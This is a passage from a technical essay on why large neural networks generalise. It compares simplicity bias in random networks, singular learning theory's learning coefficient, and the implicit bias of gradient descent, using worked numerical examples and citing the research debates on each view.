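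To test whether this matters in practice, Mingard and colleagues needed a network whose preference for simple functions they could weaken. The prior of a ReLU network barely changes with the size of its weights, so they used tanh instead, which squeezes each unit's total into the range from −1 to 1. Small weights keep tanh in its nearly linear middle part, and similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers. Large weights push most units close to −1 or 1, so a slight difference between two inputs can flip some units, and each further layer amplifies the difference. Researchers call these the ordered and chaotic regimes.

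The network had seven inputs, as before, and ten layers of 40 units. Mingard and colleagues drew the weights from Gaussians whose width, σ_w, ranged from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1 the prior was close to that of a ReLU network, and P(K) was nearly flat. At σ_w = 8 the prior still strongly favoured simple functions, and they estimate that the simplest were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the average function had a probability of only 3 × 10^-39, so even the simplest had a probability of about 3 × 10^-14, and random networks nearly always computed complicated functions.

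They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 input patterns, starting from 1,000 random initialisations and continuing until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. The training half is fitted by 2^64 functions, and choosing uniformly among them gives chance performance on the test half. On simple targets, the σ_w = 8 networks made far more test errors than the σ_w = 1 networks and typically found functions more complicated than the target. On very complicated targets, both did badly. Larger networks showed the same trend. Tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs generalised worse as σ_w or the number of layers increased. On the digits, the gap between networks with more and less bias towards simple functions narrowed when a quarter or half of the training labels were wrong.

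In these experiments, σ_w also sets where SGD starts. Large initial weights could therefore affect the results by impairing SGD rather than by changing the prior. Mingard and colleagues partly addressed this by predicting the complexity of trained networks without using SGD. A function with error rate ε fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. They multiplied this probability, for the best few functions at each level of complexity, by P(K) as measured in random networks. The prediction captured the main trends for both values of σ_w and for several targets and training-set sizes.

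### Which components create the preference

Tanh networks already show that the preference is not common to all neural networks. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, examined which parts of an architecture produce it. They gave random networks two numbers as input, evaluated them on a grid of points, and treated the outputs as the pixels of a grey image. They then measured complexity in three ways:

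- *Frequency.* They decomposed the image into waves and took the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave. A smoothly varying image scores low.
- *Order.* They did the same with polynomials in place of waves, so an image close to a straight slope scores low.
- *Compressibility.* They applied Lempel-Ziv compression to the outputs.

The three measures agreed closely. Almost every random ReLU network scored low on all of them, whatever its depth or weight size. Other components had different effects.

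| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU and similar rules | Lower |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Lower |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread | Lower; removes the effect of weight size |
| Number of units per layer | None |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine rules | Higher, especially with large weights or many layers |
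| Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do | Higher, even with ReLU |

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, combine components that lower complexity with others that raise it. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained GPT-2 networks, drawing new random weights for each, and found the sequences relatively compressible. Replacing the standard activation function with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while tanh and sine made them more complex. This suggests the small networks are a fair guide to transformers, although compressible output is only indirect evidence of a simple function.

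Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between low and high frequencies. It adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies, and training adjusts only the strength and position of each wave. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network like any other, but it was practically useless, which suggests that gradient descent cannot supply simplicity by itself. In another test, they used an architecture biased towards simple functions but started gradient descent from weights that computed a complicated one. The function it learned was not complicated, which suggests that the starting point alone doesn't determine the outcome. Neither result rules out that gradient descent adds a preference of its own in ordinary architectures.

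### Why such a prior would make networks generalise

Guess and check shows how an uneven prior can lead to generalisation. Suppose a random network fits the training set with probability p. Guess and check then takes about 1/p draws on average, so one can treat it as a choice among about 1/p hypotheses drawn before seeing the data. Berchenko uses this argument, as do Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*.

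The description-length argument then applies, with 1/p candidates instead of 2^k. The inequality is stronger here, because a network with a true error rate above ε makes no errors on m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). For a failure probability of δ, the error bound is

ε = [ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)] / m

If p = 10^-6, m = 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01 (99 percent confidence), then ε = (13.8 + 4.6)/1,000, or about 1.8 percent. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/m rather than 1/√m because the chosen network makes no training errors. The formula doesn't include the number of weights.

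The figure of 1.8 percent is slightly too low, because the number of draws is random and depends on the training set. Buzaglo and colleagues account for this with a lemma that replaces ln(1/δ) by 3 ln(2/δ), which raises the bound to about 3.0 percent. Their p is the probability that a random network gives the right answer on every possible input, which is a stricter requirement than fitting the training set. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a related theorem that needs only the probability of fitting the training set. It bounds the average error over all the networks that guess and check might return, and with the same numbers it gives about 2.6 percent.

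The argument also explains why the same networks fail to generalise when trained on random labels. There are 2^1,000 ways to give 1,000 inputs yes-or-no labels, and their probabilities add up to 1, so at most a million labellings can have a probability of 10^-6 or more. The average probability of a labelling is 2^-1,000, and at that probability the first formula gives an error bound of 70 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent error expected from guessing. A prior can give a high probability to only a tiny share of labellings, and networks generalise if the labelling of real data is in that share.

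Buzaglo and colleagues show why this is plausible when a small network could have produced the labels. They call it the teacher and the large random network the student. Assume that each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, and that all values are equally likely. A two-layer student without bias terms copies the teacher if some of its hidden units have the teacher's weights and all its other hidden units have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can be anything, since they have no effect. With d inputs, h hidden units in the teacher and H in the student, this fixes only dh + H weights, so

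p ≥ Q^−(dh + H)

Suppose there are 100 inputs, 5 hidden units in the teacher and 1,000 in the student, and 16 possible values for each weight. The student has 101,000 weights, but copying the teacher fixes only 1,500 of them. By the lemma, about 83,500 examples are enough to guarantee an error below 5 percent with 99 percent confidence. Counting every possible student as a separate hypothesis would require about 5.6 million. The guarantee applies to guess and check, which nobody could run here, because p may be as low as 10^-1,806. It also says that most of the volume that fits the data belongs to networks that generalise well. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) therefore treats the volume hypothesis, the claim that well-generalising networks fill most of this volume, as a consequence of simplicity bias and not a rival to it. (The second view has a closely related account of why some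 functions take up so much volume.)

Berchenko proves a similar result without neural networks, for random formulas built from AND and OR gates. Choosing uniformly among all Boolean functions that fit a sample gives chance performance on new inputs, but choosing uniformly among large random formulas that fit it does better if the target is simple enough, because many different formulas compute the same simple function. For black-and-white images of 784 pixels and a million examples, Berchenko estimates that a target of roughly 350,000 gates is simple enough. This estimate leaves out constant factors, and including them lowers it to below 80,000. Berchenko's general point is that building a function from random parts does not make all functions equally likely, even if every step of the construction is uniform.

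### Tasks on which simplicity hurts

A prior that makes some labellings more likely must make others less likely, so a preference for simple functions should hurt when the right function is complicated. Teney and colleagues tested this in *Neural Redshift* with a task where the answer depends on the remainder after adding whole numbers and dividing by 10, 7 or 4. The answer alternates faster with smaller divisors. A ReLU network could fit the training data for all three divisors, but it generalised only for 10. Some networks with other activation functions generalised for all three once the researchers had tuned them towards higher complexity.

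Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for the same problem in more ordinary tasks, using more than 20 data sets. They used the data to find the rule that each unit applies to its total. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed rule from fresh random weights, and an outer loop adjusted the rule to improve accuracy on data held back from the inner loop.

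For classifying images, the learned rules were hardly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a smooth version of it that closely resembles GELU, which is already widely used. When the network had to output the class of the same images as a number, learned rules were clearly more accurate than ReLU and led to more complicated functions. On 16 data sets of tabular data, such as spreadsheets with dates and categories, plain networks generally did worse than decision trees, but networks with learned rules did about as well. Teney and colleagues think this is because small changes in a table, such as a different day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly. Low complexity was still best for some of these data sets.

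Simple functions can also be the wrong ones when the training data contain a shortcut. In an experiment in *Neural Redshift*, both a handwritten digit and a band of colour next to it predicted the training labels. Networks biased towards low complexity relied on the colour. Networks biased towards intermediate complexity were best at recognising the digit, and those biased towards even higher complexity did worse.

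These findings support the claim that the architecture's prior affects what networks learn, but they narrow the explanation of why networks generalise. ReLU works well on photographs because its preference matches the data, and researchers may have settled on it by trial and error for that reason. As Mingard and colleagues noted in their comparison of SGD with random sampling, simplicity bias doesn't guarantee good generalisation and probably worsens it when the data are close to random.

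### Proxies for complexity, and the step to SGD

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so every complexity measure in these experiments is a proxy. Lempel-Ziv complexity depends on the order of the inputs and can miss regularities that a short program would exploit. Mingard and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the bound is rigorously proven only for true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large enough. They also acknowledged that nobody fully understands why the bound works so well for proxies in small systems. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) says that earlier ways of measuring the bias in trained networks rely on carefully controlled data sets, and proposes a measure based on frequency instead.

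The effect probably doesn't come from one badly chosen measure. In the Boolean experiment, a function's probability was also correlated with the length of the shortest logical formula for it, and with how often its answer changes when the input changes slightly. But a single complexity score leaves out something that affects accuracy. Teney and colleagues found that, on a collection of photographed house numbers, ReLU networks and networks with learned rules had different accuracies at the same measured complexity. The guess-and-check argument doesn't need a measure of complexity, only p, the probability of fitting the data. Complexity is used to explain why p should be large for real data, and that part of the explanation is less secure.

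A more serious objection is that the prior describes random draws, and networks aren't trained that way. To apply their theorem to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD samples the weight settings that fit the data nearly uniformly, an assumption they call informal. They think it is close enough because functions differ in volume by so many orders of magnitude that SGD would need an enormous bias of its own to reverse the order. That may well be true for a simple function and a random one. It is less clear for two fairly simple functions that generalise differently, and only experiments that compare trained networks with randomly drawn ones can settle it.

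Mingard and colleagues limit their claim in their 2025 paper. They present simplicity bias as an answer to why large networks generalise at all, and expect SGD to contribute to how well they generalise, probably by learning useful internal features. They also think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 likely comes from biases the optimiser introduces, beyond the simplicity present at initialisation.

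## The second view: training settles where weight space is most degenerate

The prior P(f) measures volume over all of weight space and is fixed before any data arrive. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, also uses volume to explain what a learner finds, but it measures the volume around one particular weight setting and counts only the nearby settings with nearly the same loss on the data. Daniel Murfet of the University of Melbourne, Jesse Hoogland of the research organisation Timaeus, Edmund Lau and others have applied it to neural networks. On this view, if two solutions have about the same loss, training is more likely to end at the more degenerate one, because more of the weight space around it has nearly the same loss.

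### The learning coefficient

If the loss for a single weight w is w², it is below 10^-4 when w is between −0.01 and 0.01. If the loss is w⁴, it is below 10^-4 when w is between −0.1 and 0.1, an interval ten times as wide. With N such weights, each of whose losses must be below 10^-4, the region for w⁴ has 10^N times the volume of the region for w².

The gap grows as the tolerance ε shrinks, because the widths are 2ε^(1/2) and 2ε^(1/4). Watanabe proved that the volume of low-loss settings follows a law of this kind for any analytic loss (roughly, one smooth enough to equal its own power series). Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the law to the neighbourhood of a single minimum:

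V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. The coefficient is 1/2 for a loss of w² and 1/4 for w⁴, and a weight with no effect on the loss contributes 0. Each time the tolerance halves, it takes about λ more bits to specify the low-loss region. A lower coefficient therefore means more volume and a simpler solution.

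If the loss curves upwards like w² in all N directions, λ is N/2, whatever the data. Neural networks differ because some of their weights can be free, like those of the unused hidden units in the student networks of Buzaglo and colleagues. Counting free weights doesn't always capture the full degeneracy, however. The minima of the loss w₁²w₂⁴ form two crossing lines, and Lau and colleagues give λ = 1/4 at the crossing, compared with 1 for w₁² + w₂².

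### Accuracy against degeneracy

Watanabe's theory describes a Bayesian learner. Such a learner starts with a probability distribution over weights and, after seeing n examples, multiplies the density at each setting w by e^(−nL(w)), where L is the average loss. The result is called the posterior. Settings whose loss exceeds that of a nearby minimum w* by much more than 1/n lose nearly all their probability. The total probability near w* is therefore roughly e^(−nL(w*)) times the volume V(1/n), and that volume is proportional to n^(−λ) if we ignore the logarithmic factor. The negative logarithm of this product is the free energy:

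F ≈ n L(w*) + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 30. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 569 and 697, so A is about 10^56 times as probable despite its higher loss. With 100,000 examples, they are about 50,115 and 49,345, so B is about 10^334 times as probable. The two are equally probable at about 19,800 examples. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the degeneracy term only in proportion to log n, so the solution with the lower loss is always more probable once the data set is large enough.

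If two solutions fit equally well, the more degenerate one remains more probable. With 50,000 examples, a λ lower by 10 makes it about 10^47 times as probable.

Degeneracy also affects generalisation. Patrick Foré of the University of Amsterdam cites Watanabe's result that the expected error of a Bayesian learner's predictions, measured as KL divergence from the truth, approaches λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. Small Inception has 1.65 million weights and 50,000 training images. If λ were half the number of weights, the error would be 16.5 nats, far worse than the 2.3 nats from guessing among ten classes. An error of 0.01 nats would require a λ of about 500.

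### Estimating the coefficient

For most networks nobody can calculate λ exactly. Lau and colleagues estimate it with a sampler that starts at the trained network and wanders nearby. Each step combines a gradient step on a small batch of examples, some random noise, and a pull back towards the start. If we ignore the pull, the sampler visits each setting with a probability proportional to e^(−nβL), where β = 1/log n. The estimate is

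λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the visited settings − loss at the start)

The one-weight examples show why this works. If the loss is w², its average over the visited settings is 1/(2nβ), so λ̂ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), so λ̂ = 1/4.

Researchers have to use judgement in choosing the strength of the pull. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the sampler needs enough room to explore the minimum's own volume, but not enough to reach neighbouring minima. Lau and colleagues checked their estimates on deep linear networks, which have no ReLU or other nonlinear function between layers, because Miki Aoyagi had worked out the exact coefficients for these networks. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights.

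They then trained ResNet18, a convolutional image network, on CIFAR-10. Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each update over to the next) all led to lower estimated coefficients and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss fell to zero in most runs. This supports the claim that more degenerate solutions generalise better. It also counts against explaining the outcome by volume alone, since only the SGD settings changed, not the architecture or data. The true coefficients for ResNet18 are unknown, so the estimates are useful mainly for comparing runs.

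### What happens during training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the coefficient while training a small language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into five stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in the model. In the first stage, the model learned which token tends to follow which. In the second, it learned common longer sequences. Over the third and fourth, it formed an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages.

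The free-energy formula suggests why such stages occur, since a Bayesian learner moves abruptly from one solution to another as n grows. But these networks were trained by gradient descent, and Hoogland and colleagues use the Bayesian process as an analogy and say that the general connection is not yet understood. Their measurements show that degeneracy and behaviour change together, but do not establish the title's stronger claim that degeneracy "drives" the change.

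*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated the coefficient for much larger models, the Pythia family up to 6.9 billion weights, and found that it rose during training. A rising coefficient means less degeneracy, so training doesn't lead to the most degenerate settings overall, which would be useless. The second view has to be that training moves to less degenerate settings only when that lowers the loss.

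Urdshals and colleagues also connected the coefficient to description length. They proved that a code that first describes a network and then uses it to encode n examples can come within about λ log n of the shortest possible average length, provided some setting of the network matches the true distribution. Without degeneracy, the excess would be (N/2) log n. A less formal argument gives the precision needed to store the weights. To keep the rise in loss below ε, each weight needs about

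(λ/N) log₂(1/ε) bits

To test this, they rounded the weights of Pythia models more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5 nats per token. Checkpoints with higher coefficients needed finer rounding, and the relationship was close to linear over a large part of training (R² = 0.98).

The result is useful because the two measurements work differently, but it is weaker than it looks in the figure. The fit leaves out some checkpoints. Both quantities also rise during training, so they could correlate without any closer connection. A more demanding test would compare separately trained networks with the same loss. Half a nat is also a large tolerance for a theory of the limit ε → 0, because it allows the geometric mean probability of the correct token to fall by 39 percent. Urdshals and colleagues say that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the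 true values.

### Why sharpness is a poor substitute for volume

Long before this work, researchers suspected that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. They usually measured sharpness by how much the loss can rise within a small box around the minimum, or by the curvature of the loss in different directions, which is given by the eigenvalues of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives).

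The rescaling that Dinh and colleagues described in 2017 changes these measures without changing the function. For an input of 1 and a target of 1, a network with one input, one hidden ReLU unit and two positive weights, a and b, has a loss of (ab − 1)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same function, but the largest curvature is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. P(f) is the same in both cases because it covers every setting that computes f. The learning coefficient is 1/2 at both points, and Lau and colleagues proved that it doesn't change under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates.

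Curvature also misses some kinds of degeneracy. A loss of w⁴ has a second derivative of zero at w = 0, as does a loss that doesn't depend on w, but a much smaller volume of weights gives low loss in the first case. In a second experiment, on a small transformer trained to do linear regression, Hoogland and colleagues found clear stage boundaries in the learning coefficient but not in Hessian statistics.

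Flatness is at best a rough local indicator of volume. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues compared flatness with P(f) directly. For the 1,000 functions that SGD found most often in the seven-input Boolean system, the two correlated fairly well. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they diverged. When the researchers rescaled the weights partway through training, flatness changed abruptly and then recovered as training continued, while P(f) was unaffected. Replacing SGD with Adam or Entropy-SGD could also break the correlation between flatness and test accuracy, even though Entropy-SGD was designed to find wide valleys. The correlation between log P(f) and test accuracy remained.

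### Does degeneracy explain generalisation?

Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that nothing in the theory guarantees that degenerate solutions are simple. His example is a learner with 15 weights that fits polynomials of up to degree four. One weight gives the constant term, the product of two others gives the coefficient of x, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. The only data point is (1, 1). The natural guess is the constant function f(x) = 1, but Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lower learning coefficient, so a Bayesian learner would be biased towards it.

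Murfet replied that he wasn't sure which function had the lower coefficient. The example does not seem to work as stated, because each function fixes five polynomial coefficients, each contributing 1/2, so λ is 5/2 for both. The logarithmic factor even favours the constant function.

It is easy to repair, though. Consider a learner with a single weight:

f(x) = w² + (1 − w²)x⁴

This function passes through (1, 1) for every w, so every setting fits the data point. The learner computes the constant 1 at w = 1 and w = −1, and x⁴ at w = 0. Its squared difference from x⁴ is proportional to w⁴, and its squared difference from the constant is proportional to (w² − 1)². This makes x⁴ more degenerate than the constant, although it is the more complicated function. At a tolerance of 10^-4 on these two quantities, the settings that approximate x⁴ form an interval of width 0.2, and those that approximate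 the constant form two intervals with a total width of 0.02.

Murfet accepted that such learners exist. In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he separated the question of how a model with far more weights than data can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He thinks the theory comes close to answering the first. He conceded that it doesn't answer the second, but said it reduces the question to why neural networks have low coefficients on natural data (along with a second quantity called the singular fluctuation). Skalse agreed that this reduction is relevant and that low coefficients are almost certainly associated with simplicity in real networks. Foré objected to Skalse's claim that the theory leaves out the parameter-function map, because λ depends on that map.

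Both points can be right, because the coefficient depends on the architecture, while the general theorems hold for good and bad architectures alike. Explaining why networks generalise also requires evidence that ordinary architectures make the right functions degenerate, and the experiments with random networks are the best such evidence so far. The second view therefore depends on the first, but it adds a way to compare individual solutions, including the same network at different points in training.

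### Finite data and the N/2 result

Skalse's other main objection is that the theorems concern the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already explains generalisation. Murfet says that how well the formula works with realistic amounts of data is an empirical question, and that it has done surprisingly well in small models. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay on the theory's limits, warns that the errors at finite data could grow exponentially with the number of weights.

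The volume at a realistic tolerance can matter more than the exact learning coefficient. For example, the loss w⁴ + 10^-6 w² has a coefficient of 1/2 because the second term dominates very close to zero, but that term dominates only at tolerances below about 10^-12. At a tolerance of 10^-4, the interval where the loss is within tolerance is still almost exactly 0.2 wide, as if the coefficient were 1/4.

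Scherlis and Belrose found an exponent of N/2 for the local volume of Pythia 31M, which is the value for a network with no degeneracy. Estimates of the learning coefficient for language models are well below N/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest two reasons for the discrepancy: their KL measure is less degenerate than the training loss, and the Gaussian weighting limits how much flat directions can contribute to the volume.

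The method may be a third reason. Suppose the divergence depends on only one of two weights, so that the true exponent is 1/2. Along almost any line from the trained network, the divergence still rises as the square of the distance, so the distance to the cutoff shrinks as the square root of the cutoff. The algorithm raises that distance to the power N, here 2, and gets an exponent of 1, which is N/2. Only the very rare lines almost exactly along the other weight's direction would reveal the degeneracy. Hoogland and colleagues make a similar point about random slices of the loss surface. The N/2 result is therefore weak evidence against degeneracy, and also a reason to doubt that the algorithm measures the volume that singular learning theory describes.

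### The assumption about SGD

The free-energy formula applies to a Bayesian learner, and nobody has shown that SGD samples the Bayesian posterior. Scherlis and Belrose think it probably doesn't, at least on small scales. In their simple model, the loss is quadratic, and many networks start from random weights and follow the gradient. If one direction has twice the curvature of another, networks in a Bayesian posterior would be spread about 1.4 times as widely along the gentler direction. Under gradient descent, the spread shrinks as e^(−t) in the gentler direction and e^(−2t) in the steeper one, so the ratio keeps growing and is about 148 by time t = 5.

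Volume could still decide which region training ends in. Scherlis and Belrose think it is more realistic to apply the volume hypothesis only between separate basins, so that larger basins attract more runs even if the networks within each basin aren't distributed by volume. Skalse is not troubled by the Bayesian assumption, because he thinks experiments comparing SGD with random sampling show that the two behave similarly. Murfet, whose work relies more on the assumption, thinks they probably differ more than Skalse believes.

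## The third view: gradient descent selects among the networks that fit

The first two explanations depend on how much of weight space each solution takes up. Behnam Neyshabur, Daniel Soudry, Suriya Gunasekar, Nathan Srebro, Sanjeev Arora, Nadav Cohen and others have instead studied the path gradient descent takes. On their view, training starts at a particular point and moves only in the directions the gradient gives it, so it ends at particular solutions even if many others fit the data. If those solutions generalise well, the volume of the others doesn't matter. For some simple models, one can calculate exactly where the path ends.

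### Linear regression

Suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example with input x = (1, 2) and target y = 5. Every setting of the weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits the example, including (5, 0), (−1, 3) and (1, 2). If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is the error multiplied by x, so each step moves the weights parallel to (1, 2). Starting from zero, gradient descent can reach only multiples of (1, 2), and the only one that fits is (1, 2) itself.

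With more examples, the gradient is a combination of their inputs, so the total change in the weights stays in the span of the inputs (all the sums of scaled inputs). If there are d weights and n linearly independent inputs, the weights never change in d − n directions. A linear model with a million weights and 50,000 linearly independent inputs would keep its starting values in 950,000 directions. Training can reach only the solution closest to the starting weights. If the weights start at zero, this is the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights).

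*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023), a set of lectures by Srebro, notes that SGD and several faster methods also end at this solution. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, ends at a different one. If it always changes the weight with the largest gradient, it ends at (0, 2.5) in the example, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. Both solutions fit the training example, but for the new input (1, 0), coordinate descent's solution predicts 0 and the other predicts 1.

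Each weight setting here computes a different function, so training can't favour one function because more weight settings compute it. The optimiser and the starting point together determine which function training reaches. From (3, 0), gradient descent would end at (3.4, 0.8).

### Separable classification

Now suppose the model answers "yes" when the weighted sum is positive and "no" when it is negative. If some weights classify every training example correctly, the data are linearly separable, and infinitely many other weights do too. Multiplying such weights by a number greater than 1 leaves the answers unchanged but lowers the usual logistic loss, so the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and no finite weights minimise it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the meaningful outcome is then the direction of the weights, not their size.

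Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the maximum-margin separator. This is the boundary whose smallest distance to any training example is as large as possible. If ŵ is the shortest weight vector for which every example's weighted sum has the right sign and a size of at least 1, the weights after t steps are

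w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

For almost all data sets, ρ(t) stays bounded, so the first term eventually dominates. The result holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size. It is therefore stronger than the result for regression, where the starting point permanently affects the solution.

The reason is the tail of the loss, where an example with a weighted sum of m on the correct side contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m). If two examples are at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary and the weight vector has length 10, their weighted sums are 10 and 20, so the closer example contributes about e^10, or 22,000, times as much. As the weight vector grows, all but the closest examples come to have almost no effect on its direction, and the boundary moves away from those closest examples.

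In a small test, Soudry and colleagues placed two positive examples at (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) and two negative examples opposite them across the origin. Every direction in a range of about 127 degrees separates the positive examples from the negative ones. Gradient descent approaches the direction in the middle of that range, (1, 1).

Gradient descent approaches its final direction very slowly. The distance to that direction shrinks as 1/log t, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Over the same steps, the training loss shrinks as 1/t and so falls a thousandfold. Nacson, Lee and colleagues proved in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) that much larger steps can make the direction converge considerably faster for linear models with an exponential loss.

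According to *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), this kind of result can explain generalisation. When inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, only some of the infinitely many separating directions generalise. Gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin, and classical theorems guarantee low error for predictors with large margins.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 long after it had fitted the training data. Between 400 and 4,000 passes over the training set, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the norm of the last layer's weights grew from 20.3 to 27.5. The validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because larger weights make the remaining mistakes more confident, yet the validation error fell from 9.1 to 8.9 percent. These results are consistent with the theorem, but the improvement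 in validation error is small. That error had already fallen from 12.4 to 9.1 percent while the network still made a few training errors, so slow growth of the margin at the end of training explains little of how well this network generalises.

The theorem also depends on the optimizer and the loss. In a similar test, Adam reached zero training error, but the weights ended up pointing in a different direction. Nacson and colleagues proved that losses whose tails fall off more slowly do not lead to the maximum margin either. They also showed that adding linear layers does not change the outcome. For ReLU networks, Soudry and colleagues could extend the theorem only to training a single layer, and only after the units have stopped switching on and off. They point out that non-linear networks have many equivalent maximum-margin solutions, so something else must determine which one training reaches.

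### A product of two weights

The smallest network in which many settings compute the same function has two weights, u and v, and multiplies its input by uv. Let the input be 1, the target 2 and the loss ½(uv − 2)². Every point on the curve uv = 2 fits. Researchers usually analyse gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. Here it changes the weights at the rates

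du/dt = −(uv − 2)v  and  dv/dt = −(uv − 2)u

Multiplying the first equation by 2u and the second by 2v shows that u² and v² always change at the same rate, so u² − v² stays constant. If training starts at (1, 0.5), this difference stays at 0.75. The path meets the curve uv = 2 at about (1.55, 1.29) and cannot reach any other point on it.

All the points on the curve compute the same function, so the conserved quantity in that example only determines which of them training reaches. It can also affect the function if more than one fits the data. A linear model with coefficients uv, where u is a single weight and v = (v₁, v₂), combines the two examples. For the same data, x = (1, 2) and y = 5, gradient flow conserves u² − v₁² − v₂². The starting points u = 1, v = (1, 0) and u = 10, v = (0.1, 0) compute the same function, with coefficients (1, 0). But training takes the coefficients to about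 (2.31, 1.35) from the first and about (1.80, 1.60) from the second. In the second case u hardly changes, so the model behaves almost like plain linear regression.

Conserved quantities can also prevent training from reaching any network that fits. If the target is −2 and training starts at (1, 1), the difference is zero and the two weights remain equal. Their product can't become negative, so both shrink towards zero and training stalls there. From (1, 0.5), v can pass through zero, and training reaches about (1.55, −1.29).

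### Conservation laws in larger networks

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, define a conservation law as a function of the weights that stays constant under gradient flow from any start and on any data set. A function is conserved exactly when the direction in which it increases fastest is perpendicular to every loss gradient that some data set could produce. For the two-weight network, those gradients all point along (v, u), and u² − v² increases fastest along (2u, −2v), which is perpendicular to (v, u), so u² − v² is conserved.

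To check whether they had missed any conservation laws, Marcotte and colleagues also had to count directions the weights can reach indirectly. A car can't move directly sideways, but a driver can shift it sideways by steering while moving forwards and back. Similarly, alternating between data sets can move the weights in a direction that no single gradient has. They add these combined directions to the original ones using a construction called a Lie algebra. The number of independent conservation laws is then the number of weights minus the number of independent directions.

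A two-layer ReLU network without biases has exactly one conservation law per hidden unit: the sum of the unit's squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights stays constant. A network with 512 hidden units and more than a million weights, like one of those in the random-label experiment, would therefore have only 512 laws if it had no biases.

We can also infer little from these laws about which functions training can reach. The rescaling that Dinh and colleagues described leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged, but as its factor α runs from zero to infinity, the conserved difference takes every possible value. Each function can therefore be computed by weights that satisfy all the laws. Training may still be unable to reach those weights, as the stalled example shows. In a network with one output, if a hidden unit's outgoing weight starts out larger in magnitude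 than the norm of its incoming weights, that outgoing weight can never change sign. This probably matters little in a wide network with units of both signs.

The connection between such symmetries and conserved quantities resembles Noether's theorem in physics, by which every continuous symmetry of a physical system gives a conservation law. In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) showed that for gradient flow, by contrast, a symmetry need not give a law, although independent laws always give independent symmetries. For example, a linear network made of two 2 × 2 matrices has four independent continuous symmetries but only three independent laws, because rotating the hidden layer gives no additional law. They also repaired a gap in an earlier proof that all other laws are, locally, functions of a complete set.

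Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, extended the laws to residual networks and to transformers without normalisation layers. They also bounded how far the conserved quantities drift under SGD with a constant step size. The bound grows with the number of steps times the square of the step size, so halving the step size and doubling the number of steps halves the bound. Measurements on a ResNet-18 agreed with this, though they covered only 50 steps and used no momentum or weight decay (which shrinks all weights slightly at each step).

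Common training recipes weaken or remove the conservation laws. With weight decay, u² − v² in the two-weight example shrinks exponentially, so the influence of the starting weights gradually fades. Momentum generally leaves fewer laws, and these depend on time and on how fast the weights are moving, as Marcotte and colleagues had found in *Keep the Momentum* (2024). They also tested a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. In numerical tests on two-layer linear networks, they found no laws except in the two-weight case, where |u| − |v| stays constant. Starting from (1, 0.5), this version would end at about (1.69, 1.19). Conservation laws are therefore a poor guide to what happens in language models, which people usually train with Adam and weight decay.

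### Steps of finite size

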